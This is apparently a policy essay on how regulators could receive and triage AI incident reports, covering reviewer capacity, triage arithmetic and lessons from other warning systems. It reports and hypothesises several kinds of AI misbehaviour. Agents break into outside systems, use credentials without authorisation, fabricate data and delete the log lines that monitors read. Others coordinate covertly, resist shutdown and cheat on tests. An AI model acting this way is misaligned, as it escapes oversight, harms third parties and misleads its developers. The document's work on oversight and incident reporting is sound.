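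Under a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, some providers must now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through member states. The AI Office will deal with fewer intermediaries but have to do more of the first reading itself. Schwab and colleagues note that the Act also sets deadlines and fines for these reports, which is rare among the jurisdictions they surveyed.

H.R. 9477 would send reports to the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department has a specialist unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* calls the center "tiny" and gives no headcount, but puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the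 whole budget would pay for 40 people, who would also have to test models and write standards. Processing reports on the scale of ASRS would cost $3 million a year, or 30% of the budget.

The center has no permanent leader either. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring more money. The critics' worry would apply to incident reports too, because officials could spare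 a company embarrassment by marking a report as harmless.

In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

October's federal guidance asks developers to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with CAISSI and a new center at the NSA. It also reminds them to send CISA any cybersecurity reports the law requires, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes. CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, but has since added more than 200 and expects to add more than 400 others, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). Many of the new staff could still be learning the job when CIRCIA reports start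 to arrive.

A single breach could soon require reports to several of these offices, which could cause the same confusion over duplicates that NHTSA had. California's law partly addresses this by letting Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then comply by following the federal standards instead. This would reduce duplication, but the federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state's reviewers might receive none.

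### The White House's disclosure process

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Anthropic's visa applications prompted the group's first action, an instruction to disclose incidents immediately.

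Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started the clock. It runs out on about February 12, 2027. Until Michael finishes designing the reporting system, developers have been told to report incidents but have no settled definition of one.

The White House describes a broad system, meant to carry early warnings and notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and users of a popular chatbot may try thousands of them a day. Because the federal definition of a control incident excludes behavior that an attacker induced, a successful jailbreak might belong in Michael's system but not in CAISSI's.

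No law backs the instruction yet. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Two days later, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

In the same interview, Clayton called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". Those aims conflict. Aviation addressed this problem by sending reports to NASA, which can't punish anyone. The task force, by contrast, includes the head of an agency that sues companies, and it plans a coordination committee with the Department of Justice. As Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a prosecutor or plaintiff establish what a company knew and when. The task force's leaders have also warned that they won't tolerate "delayed notification".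 A company might respond by quickly sending many short, guarded reports, which would be the hardest kind to sort.

### Whether a California report is enough to rank

The four items in a California report (the date, the reasons, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use) are enough for a reader to know that a death should be reviewed first. They are much less useful for prioritizing reports under the deception clause, where most of the early warnings would be.

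Two reports could be almost identical in the four required items even though one describes a quirk and the other may well describe a precursor. In two invented examples, an agent in an internal test skipped a step and then deleted part of its log, and both reports give deception of the developer as the reason for reporting. In the first, an engineer had told the agent to tidy up old files, and it never deleted a log again. In the second, the agent deleted only the lines that a monitor reads, and did so in 40 of 50 repeat runs.

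The most useful missing fact is how often the behavior recurs. Participants at a NIST workshop in May said that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A developer should therefore report how many times it reran the task and what happened each time. The participants also wanted common formats for incident reports. NIST plans to examine what information such reports should share, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

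With a narrow trigger, the four items the law requires in a report may be enough, because an official who receives five reports a year can phone each developer for more detail. With 10,000 reports, a half-hour call about each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work for three people, before anyone had investigated anything. The law's list looks like a minimum, so Cal OES could probably ask for more on its form without waiting for the legislature.

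### Five reviewers and 10,000 reports

Suppose a broad rule delivers all 10,000 odd behaviors from the first invented example, including the 20 precursors, to an office with five reviewers. Each reads 4 reports a day, or one every two hours, for 220 days a year. Together they read

5 × 4 × 220 = 4,400 reports,

which is 44% of the total. If they read in random order, they will meet 44% of the 20 precursors, or 8.8 on average.

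The harm trigger yields only 2 precursors. If reviewers would recognize both, the broad rule does worse only when they recognize fewer than 2 ÷ 8.8, or about 23%, of the precursors they read. Tired or bored reviewers might fall that low, since long runs of false alarms can weaken attention. The office can largely guard against a worse result by adding a box for actual harm to the form, so that reviewers read the two harm reports first. They would still have time for 4,398 others, which would include about 8 more precursors.

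Random reading stops being worthwhile as the number of reports grows. If the number of precursors stayed at 20 while the office received 44,000 reports, the 4,400 readings would include only 2 precursors on average. With about a million reports a year, the top of the earlier range for a single developer, they would include fewer than 0.1.

A quick first sort changes the result much more than extra effort on each report. Suppose the reviewers first spend five minutes on every report and put it in a "read" or "leave" pile. This takes 833 hours, the time needed for 417 full readings, and leaves time for 3,983. Suppose also that the sort is mediocre and puts 80% of the precursors in the "read" pile, along with 20% of everything else. The pile then holds 16 precursors and 1,996 other reports, and the reviewers can finish it by about the middle of the year. They can spend the remaining 1,971 readings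 on a random sample of the "leave" pile, which will include about one of the 4 precursors the sort missed.

Sorting reports before reading them can also make reviewers miss more precursors. Suppose precursors tend to come with long, reassuring explanations, and reviewers mistake reassurance for safety. They put only 20% of the precursors in the "read" pile, along with 40% of the other reports. Reading that pile takes all their time, and they see 4 precursors, fewer than half as many as they would have seen by reading at random.

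| What the office does (invented figures) | Reports read in full | Precursors among them | Share reviewers must recognize to match the harm trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives harm reports only | 2 | 2 | n/a |
| Reads in random order | 4,400 | 8.8 | 23% |
| Sorts first, moderately well | 3,983 | 17 | 12% |
| Sorts first, badly | 3,983 | 4 | 50% |

### When a report is worth reading

Whether to read a report depends on the chance *p* that it describes a precursor, the cost *C* of reading it, and the value *V* of catching a precursor. Reading pays on average if *pV* is greater than *C*, or

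*p* > *C* / *V*.

If a reviewer costs $250,000 a year and reads 880 reports in that time, each report costs about $284 to review. *V* is much harder to estimate. Suppose catching a precursor lets somebody reduce the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Then *V* is $1 million, and a report is worth reading if the chance that it describes a precursor is more than about 0.03%, or one in 3,500.

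The unsorted pile has a precision of 0.2%, or one in 500, which is seven times the threshold. Even the "leave" pile from the moderately good sort, with 4 precursors in 7,988 reports, is above it. Reading all 10,000 reports would take between 11 and 12 reviewers. The additional staff would cost about $1.6 million a year and read the other 11.2 precursors, at about $142,000 each. In this example, then, the office lacks the reviewers to read 5,600 reports that are worth reading despite their low precision.

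With a fixed staff, reading one report means another goes unread. The office's budget determines how many reports it can read, so the office can't use the rule to set that number. It can only read the most promising ones first.

The conclusion that staff is the limit depends on what *C* includes. If an AI report cost the developer three times what it cost the office, roughly the ratio of hours that NHTSA expects for crash reports, the total cost per report would be about $1,136 and the threshold would rise to 0.11%. If reviewers also recognized only half of the precursors they read, the threshold would double to 0.23%, just above the precision of the unsorted pile. Low precision would then be a good reason not to collect all 10,000 reports, though it would no longer be one if *V* were $10 million.

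*V* also depends on whether anybody can act on a warning. California's law lets Cal OES pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing regulators could address some of the reported risks without new powers over AI. If no agency can require a fix, the value of catching a precursor depends on whether the developer is willing to act on it.

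### Sorting by AI models

A language model could sort 10,000 reports in hours, saving the 833 hours of quick reading in the example. It could also group reports that describe the same fault. But nobody has yet had that many real reports to test how accurately a model sorts them. Accuracy figures from other kinds of text would not be enough to establish this, because an AI incident report may describe behavior that nobody has seen before.

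Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that anyone who checks only an AI agent's final result, such as a correctly booked flight, can miss a huge mistake in the steps that led to it. A report with four short items gives the model reading it little more than the final result, and even a better model can't recover a fact that the developer left out.

Similar models used to judge one another may also make the same mistakes. Suppose an agency uses two models as sorters, a person reads any report that either one flags, and each model misses 20% of precursors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 4% of precursors, which is fewer than one of the 20 on average. If their mistakes are identical, the agency still misses 4, as it would with one model. Models trained on similar text with similar methods are likely to fall somewhere in between. An American agency would also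 probably buy its sorter from one of the few companies whose incidents it reads about.

The sorter might mislead the agency as well as make honest mistakes. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to minimize this. Their argument concerns the model under investigation, but it also gives an agency reason to be careful about its own sorter.

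A report may also quote text that the misbehaving agent wrote. If the report includes a faked log, like those from the Hugging Face breach, a sorter that treats the log as accurate could rank the report too low. Instructions planted in the log might also influence the sorter directly. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence, and relying on records that the agent could not access.

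Agencies could test a sorter before relying on it. Under the federal guidance, developers should have both people and AI systems try to defeat their monitors, and a regulator could run a similar test by planting test reports among real ones. If the sorter flagged 80 of 100 planted precursors, its true detection rate for precursors of that kind would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The test would provide little evidence of how well the sorter detects new kinds of precursor, which are the ones a regulator most needs to find.

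Reading a random sample of the rejected reports would also cover new kinds, but it is a weak check when precursors are rare. In the example with the moderately good sort, reviewers read about a quarter of the rejected reports, yet they would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 4 missed precursors and might wrongly conclude that the sort was perfect.

It therefore seems safer to use AI to rank reports for human readers than to let it choose which reports go unread. Ranking still leaves the office short of readers, because someone has to read the highest-ranked reports.

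### Sorting by developers

Developers know far more about an incident than any agency does, because they have the full logs and the agent's instructions and can rerun the task to see whether the behavior recurs. The October guidance recommends that developers score the severity of incidents, as National Law Review notes. A regulator could ask for that score on every report and read the highest-scoring reports first, with almost no extra work.

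A developer also has reasons to prefer a low score, since a high one may bring investigators, delay a product or help a plaintiff. Makers of medical devices have a similar interest when they decide which malfunctions to bundle. Even without intending to deceive, an engineer who has spent months on a model may find the innocent explanation of its behavior more convincing than an outsider would.

Disclosures so far have often been slow. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May that involved its Gemini model, according to TechRadar. These intervals don't show whether the companies judged the incidents unimportant, failed to notice them, or were still investigating. A severity score would help only where companies misjudged an incident's importance, and it might lengthen delays from investigation if companies waited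 until they were sure of the score.

Random checks would make it riskier for developers to underrate reports. If an agency read a random quarter of the reports that developers ranked low, as the reviewers in the example had time to do, an official would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing a real precursor that a developer had ranked low. Officials would have no chance of seeing it this way if the developer had never filed the report, so developers' rankings are easier to check than their decisions about which incidents to report.

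Outside auditors could check the rankings too. Kupor suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify, and said the government would not just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work" (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). But the Associated Press notes that the large developers can limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. An auditor would need access to the low-ranked incidents and the logs behind them, and the developer must not be able to withdraw that access after a bad finding.

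When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers. The developer has no logs of what the model does there, so it can't sort those incidents. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to the companies that deploy models and agents, with systems that make reports easier to file. That would capture incidents developers can't see, but it would also send reviewers more reports from companies that are less able to rerun a task or explain a model's behavior.

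## Which designs separate precursors from quirks

The table compares the six warning systems that have operated long enough to show results. It leaves out CIRCIA because nobody has yet had to file a report under it.

| System | Penalty for silence | Cost of filing | Time to respond | Read singly or searched | Similar events merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports (SARs) | Heavy fines | Staff time, no fee | No deadline | Mostly searched | Only continuing activity by one customer |
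| Hospital bedside alarms | None, a machine decides | Almost nothing | Seconds to minutes | Singly | No |
| Air traffic conflict alerts | None, a machine decides | Almost nothing | Seconds | Singly | No |
| Crash reports (NHTSA) | Legal duty | About two hours | Days | Singly | Reports of the same crash |
| Aviation reports (ASRS) | None, and immunity for filing | A form and an admission | Five working days | Singly, then searched | Reports of the same event, after reading |
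| Device reports (FDA) | Legal duty with penalties | Staff time, less for summaries | No deadline | Both | Often, before the FDA sees them |

Overload is clearest where people had to handle near-identical events one at a time. A few patients set off a large share of the hospital alarms, and the FDA's reviewers once read thousands of similar malfunction reports a month. Time pressure explains less of the overload than one might expect. The FDA's reviewers struggled even though they didn't have to respond within seconds. Air traffic controllers did, but they apparently kept responding to true alerts.

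Penalties for not reporting seem to do the most damage when the trigger is vague. Banks file millions of reports because they can rarely be sure they won't be penalized for not filing. Carmakers are also legally required to report, but they can usually tell whether a car hit something, and NHTSA needs only about three people to screen the reports.

Reporting systems tend to produce useful lessons when experts read the original reports. ASRS analysts can phone a pilot before they merge any reports. Searching bank reports works well when an investigator already has a suspect, but it reveals new suspects much less often.

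Six systems are too few to show which of these features matters most. Even if each of the five features were a yes or no, there would be 32 combinations, and the table could contain at most six. The systems also differ in staffing and in how often a report describes something real. The comparison can suggest designs for AI incident reporting without proving that any will work.

### Tying reports to catastrophic risk

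California's required link to catastrophic risk can cause misses, because a developer may be unable to establish the link before anyone investigates.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a link that is easier to test. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. A general claim, such as that the model is not a serious cyber threat, would rest on narrower ones, for example that it can't help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

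One possible rule is to report any event that weakens a claim in a developer's safety case. If the case claims that agents cannot leave their sandbox, an agent that gets out disproves the claim even if it touches nothing outside, and nobody has to estimate the chance of 50 casualties. But a developer could write claims so vague that nothing weakens them, and an unforeseen event may not bear on any claim. The rule could also produce many false alarms because it doesn't set a minimum for "weakens", so every minor evasion would count against a claim that the model respects its limits.

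Ortega's scheme covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. He notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

In August 2026 OpenAI proposed a different test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential data. Such behavior would count even if no harm followed. The monitoring duty would also fix a weakness of H.R. 9477, under which a developer that doesn't look for incidents has little to report.

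The request is still narrow, because it covers only conduct that threatens both a third party's security controls and its confidential information. The Anthropic model that sent visa applications through a live government form may have threatened neither. The request also wouldn't cover a model that fakes its logs to mislead its own developer, unless the deception helped it attack somebody else.

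OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, covers behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company will disclose problems such as unauthorized actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. An incident need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern to be disclosed, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

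If OpenAI can recognize these behaviors well enough to publish them, it could probably also report them to a regulator, though a company can reasonably want more discretion in a voluntary program than under a law with million-dollar penalties.

### Reporting what is new

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three kinds: unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either. They think a wide trigger is practical as long as the reports are short, and would keep narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

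OpenAI uses a similar test to choose what to publish. It prioritizes new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behavior, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). It first published six cases from the previous six months. In one, a model working on long tasks wrote summaries to continue from and added instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looking for a California county's earnings figures used an exposed access key without authorization, still couldn't get the figures, and invented them.

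Six public cases each describe a different way for a model to go wrong, but OpenAI warns that they are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). A regulator that received only such cases would learn what kinds of misbehavior exist, but not whether any kind was becoming more common.

A novelty test also risks discarding repeats, and a repeat can be more informative than the original event. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model tends to turn to real systems when practice ones fail. An agent then does exactly that, which is ten times as likely if the model has the tendency as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the tendency rises to

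(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 34%.

If the behavior happens again in an unrelated test that another team built, the chance rises to about 84%. If it happens again because of the same badly built test, the official learns almost nothing. A good novelty test would therefore exclude repeats with the same explanation but keep those under new conditions.

Whether an incident gets reported also depends on who has to be surprised by it. A developer that has warned that its model sometimes cheats could argue that later cheating was expected. It may also not see why outsiders would care. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment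 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a separate criterion for escalating incidents, but rejected it as insufficient by itself. They ask instead whether earlier incidents had the same cause, and whether a near miss revealed a failure that could affect other systems. An outsider can answer those questions more easily than judge whether a developer was surprised.

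### Behavior that a test was built to elicit

If developers don't have to report behavior that a test was designed to elicit, they file many fewer reports, but a precursor that first appears in such a test goes unreported.

GovAI recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A law could follow much of this recommendation and still exclude staged tests in which the model does what the testers were trying to provoke. For example, it could cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had not designed its evaluation to provoke.

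A legislature could also exclude single results from staged tests but require developers to report the rates. If a model resisted shutdown in 2 of 1,000 trials and its successor did so in 60 of 1,000, the change would be worth knowing about even if the trials were artificial. Developers would have to keep the test the same, because changing its difficulty could also change the rate.

Such a rule would also need to set a minimum amount of testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports depend on risk assessments and the law sets no minimum, companies have an incentive to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously. They suggest letting companies anonymize and combine reports so no company suffers for finding a problem.

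### Urgent notices and periodic summaries

Arnold and Llerena favor a law that requires immediate notice of a few events and periodic summaries of the rest. They would require rapid reports only for a small set of the most severe incidents, and they think even events like the Hugging Face breach may allow more time. If a full report would interfere with containing the problem, the developer could send a simple notice first.

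For the urgent list, Gomez and colleagues' criteria include three events that need no confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. Theft of weights is fairly easy to define, but "loss of control" would need a definition that excludes an agent merely ignoring one instruction.

OpenAI's framework gives the most complicated cases the most time. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for larger investigations, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have fallen into this last group. Allowing more time makes sense for a public explanation, which has to be right, but is a poor way to warn an authority or a victim.

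After discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A short reporting deadline would have addressed the delay, and naming a recipient for reports would have addressed the misdirected email.

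Early notice also has to lead to a fuller account. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers for this reason. GovAI goes further and recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU does not require.

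The main risk of periodic summaries is delay. OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents in May, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 9. A quarterly summary covering April to June and due a month later would have arrived after the attack began. A monthly summary for May, due at the end of June, would have arrived before it, but would have mentioned the activity only if OpenAI had thought it worth including.

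An alarm based on the rate of cases could shorten the delay. Suppose a developer normally finds 900 cases a month in which an agent falsely claims to have run a check. If the cases were independent, the monthly total would typically vary by about 30 in either direction, so 1,000 cases in a month would justify immediate notice, though no single case would. But one faulty instruction can cause a cluster of false claims, so the threshold would have to be higher.

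Gomez and colleagues propose this sort of alarm for harms that never stop completely. They say regulators would first need agreed categories and continuous monitoring. They acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded to set reliable baselines, and that developers hold most of the data. If each developer set its own baseline, a company whose models often misbehave could treat that as normal.

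### Grouping, sampling and revising the list

Grouping incidents by shared cause, as DORA requires of EU financial firms, can catch problems that would go unreported if each incident were assessed alone, as well as reduce the number of reports. Suppose a faulty update causes six outages at a bank, each affecting a different 20,000 clients. No single outage passes DORA's threshold of 100,000 affected clients, but together they affect 120,000.

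Grouping reports incorrectly can hide an unusual case among routine ones, and the FDA's summaries may do this. Developers also see only their own incidents. If agents from three companies misuse the same outside tool, each company may report the misuse as an isolated problem, so the agency would have to look for shared causes itself.

An agency could check how developers group and rank events by choosing cases at random from each summary and asking for the full logs. If a developer had misfiled 5% of the cases in a category, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 4 of 8,000 cases were misfiled, the chance would be about 3%. Random sampling is therefore good at exposing careless or dishonest sorting, but it will seldom find a rare precursor.

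Sampling works only if the logs still exist and somebody can tell which developer's agent was responsible. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.

A targeted search can find more problems than a random sample of the same size. OpenAI has AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then group the problems they find. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. If the same were true of precursors, a precision of 0.2% would rise to no more than about 0.4%. The method would also miss an agent that misbehaves with no user present.

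In an invented example that combines these options, the office with five reviewers again faces 10,000 odd behaviors, including 20 precursors. Developers report 50 events immediately, of which 8 are precursors, and summarize the other 9,950 in 300 groups. The reviewers read the 50 urgent reports, the 300 summaries and five random cases from each group. They read 1,850 items in total, less than half of what they can read in a year.

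If the summaries make 6 of the remaining 12 precursors obvious, and the random cases include about one more, the reviewers will see about 15 of the 20. If developers bury all 12 among routine cases, the reviewers will see about 10. They would see about 9 by reading 4,400 unsorted reports. The advantage of this design depends almost entirely on how honestly and carefully developers write the summaries.

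GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbors, which protect a company from some consequences of what it reports, to encourage candid, early reports. There is a precedent in aviation, where pilots receive limited immunity. An AI safe harbor could likewise apply only if the developer reported promptly and preserved its logs. A careless company could use it to escape responsibility, which is a good reason to start with a trial.

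Finally, the legislature could let the regulator revise the list of reportable events. Arnold and Llerena support a narrow version of this power because an event becomes less informative once people understand how it happens. OpenAI also plans to develop more objective disclosure criteria with regulators, other developers and outside researchers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

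If the regulator drops a category of reports, it risks losing the evidence that would show the change was a mistake, as NHTSA did with minor crashes. It could reduce that risk by continuing to sample the dropped category. It could also come under pressure to cut whatever companies find embarrassing, so it should publish its reasons for each change and the number of useful reports each category has produced.

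### Five behaviors under five rules

The next table applies five possible rules to five behaviors, assuming that nobody was hurt. The rules work as follows:

- **Catastrophic link:** the developer reports behavior that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.
- **Novelty:** it reports kinds of behavior that nobody has described before.
- **Elicited excluded:** it reports all deceptive or unauthorized behavior, except what a test was built to elicit.
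- **Third-party security:** it reports conduct that meets the definition in OpenAI's request. The table assumes that developers would have to report what their monitoring found.
- **Two speeds:** it immediately reports unauthorized entry into outside systems and the three events on Gomez and colleagues' list. It summarizes everything else each month, including rates from staged tests.

"At once" means within the rule's normal deadline, and an asterisk marks a disputed cell.

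| Behavior | Catastrophic link | Novelty | Elicited excluded | Third-party security | Two speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a coding test | Lost | Lost* | At once* | Lost | Summarized |
| Falsely claiming to have run a check | Lost | Lost | At once | Lost | Summarized |
| Resisting shutdown in a staged test | Lost | Lost | Lost* | Lost | Summarized* |
| Entering an outside company's systems | Lost* | At once* | At once | At once* | At once |
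| Coordinating with other agents without permission | Lost | At once* | At once | Lost* | Summarized* |

Arnold and Llerena describe a METR coding test in which a model was supposed to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version. Cheating is an old behavior, but this method may have been new, so a novelty test must specify whether the behavior or the method has to be new. If any new method qualifies, inventive models will trigger a steady stream of reports. The exclusion for elicited behavior is also disputed. The test was meant to measure ability, but a developer that keeps using a test known to provoke cheating might claim that the test is now designed to elicit cheating.

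When a model resists shutdown in a staged test, the testers may have told it to finish its task at any cost. If so, its resistance is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and excluding the result loses nothing important. A developer could rerun the test with neutral instructions and report at once if the model still disables the shutdown command, since waiting for a monthly summary may be too slow.

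**Entering an outside company's systems.** Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified as a reportable incident is disputed in Europe as well as in California. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, although non-binding European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

The novelty test is also unreliable here. An autonomous break-in was new in July, but by November several developers had disclosed one, so a strict test might have stopped requiring reports just as the problem spread. Arnold and Llerena's version avoids this because it also covers security failures, whether or not they are new.

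OpenAI's definition covers most break-ins, but it might not cover an agent that entered a company's systems and could reach only public files. Even with a clear definition, the rules need to specify who reports. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. The lab may have had the best records of what happened, but Google was able to change the model.

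**Coordinating with other agents without permission** is the hardest behavior to classify. In one of OpenAI's six cases, models looking for missing input files used an internal software repository as a message board. They never recovered the files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also used a message board.

At first, the two cases could have looked the same. A novelty test would cover the first such message board but perhaps not the next. OpenAI's definition would cover neither until the agents' conduct threatened an outside company. Under the two-speed rule, a harmless search for files would go in a summary, but so would a message board where agents were still planning an attack, unless the planning already amounted to loss of control. The rule would work better if it also required immediate notice when agents discuss getting past a security barrier or hiding from a monitor. The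 developer would then have to read the messages and treat them as reportable before any agent acted on them.
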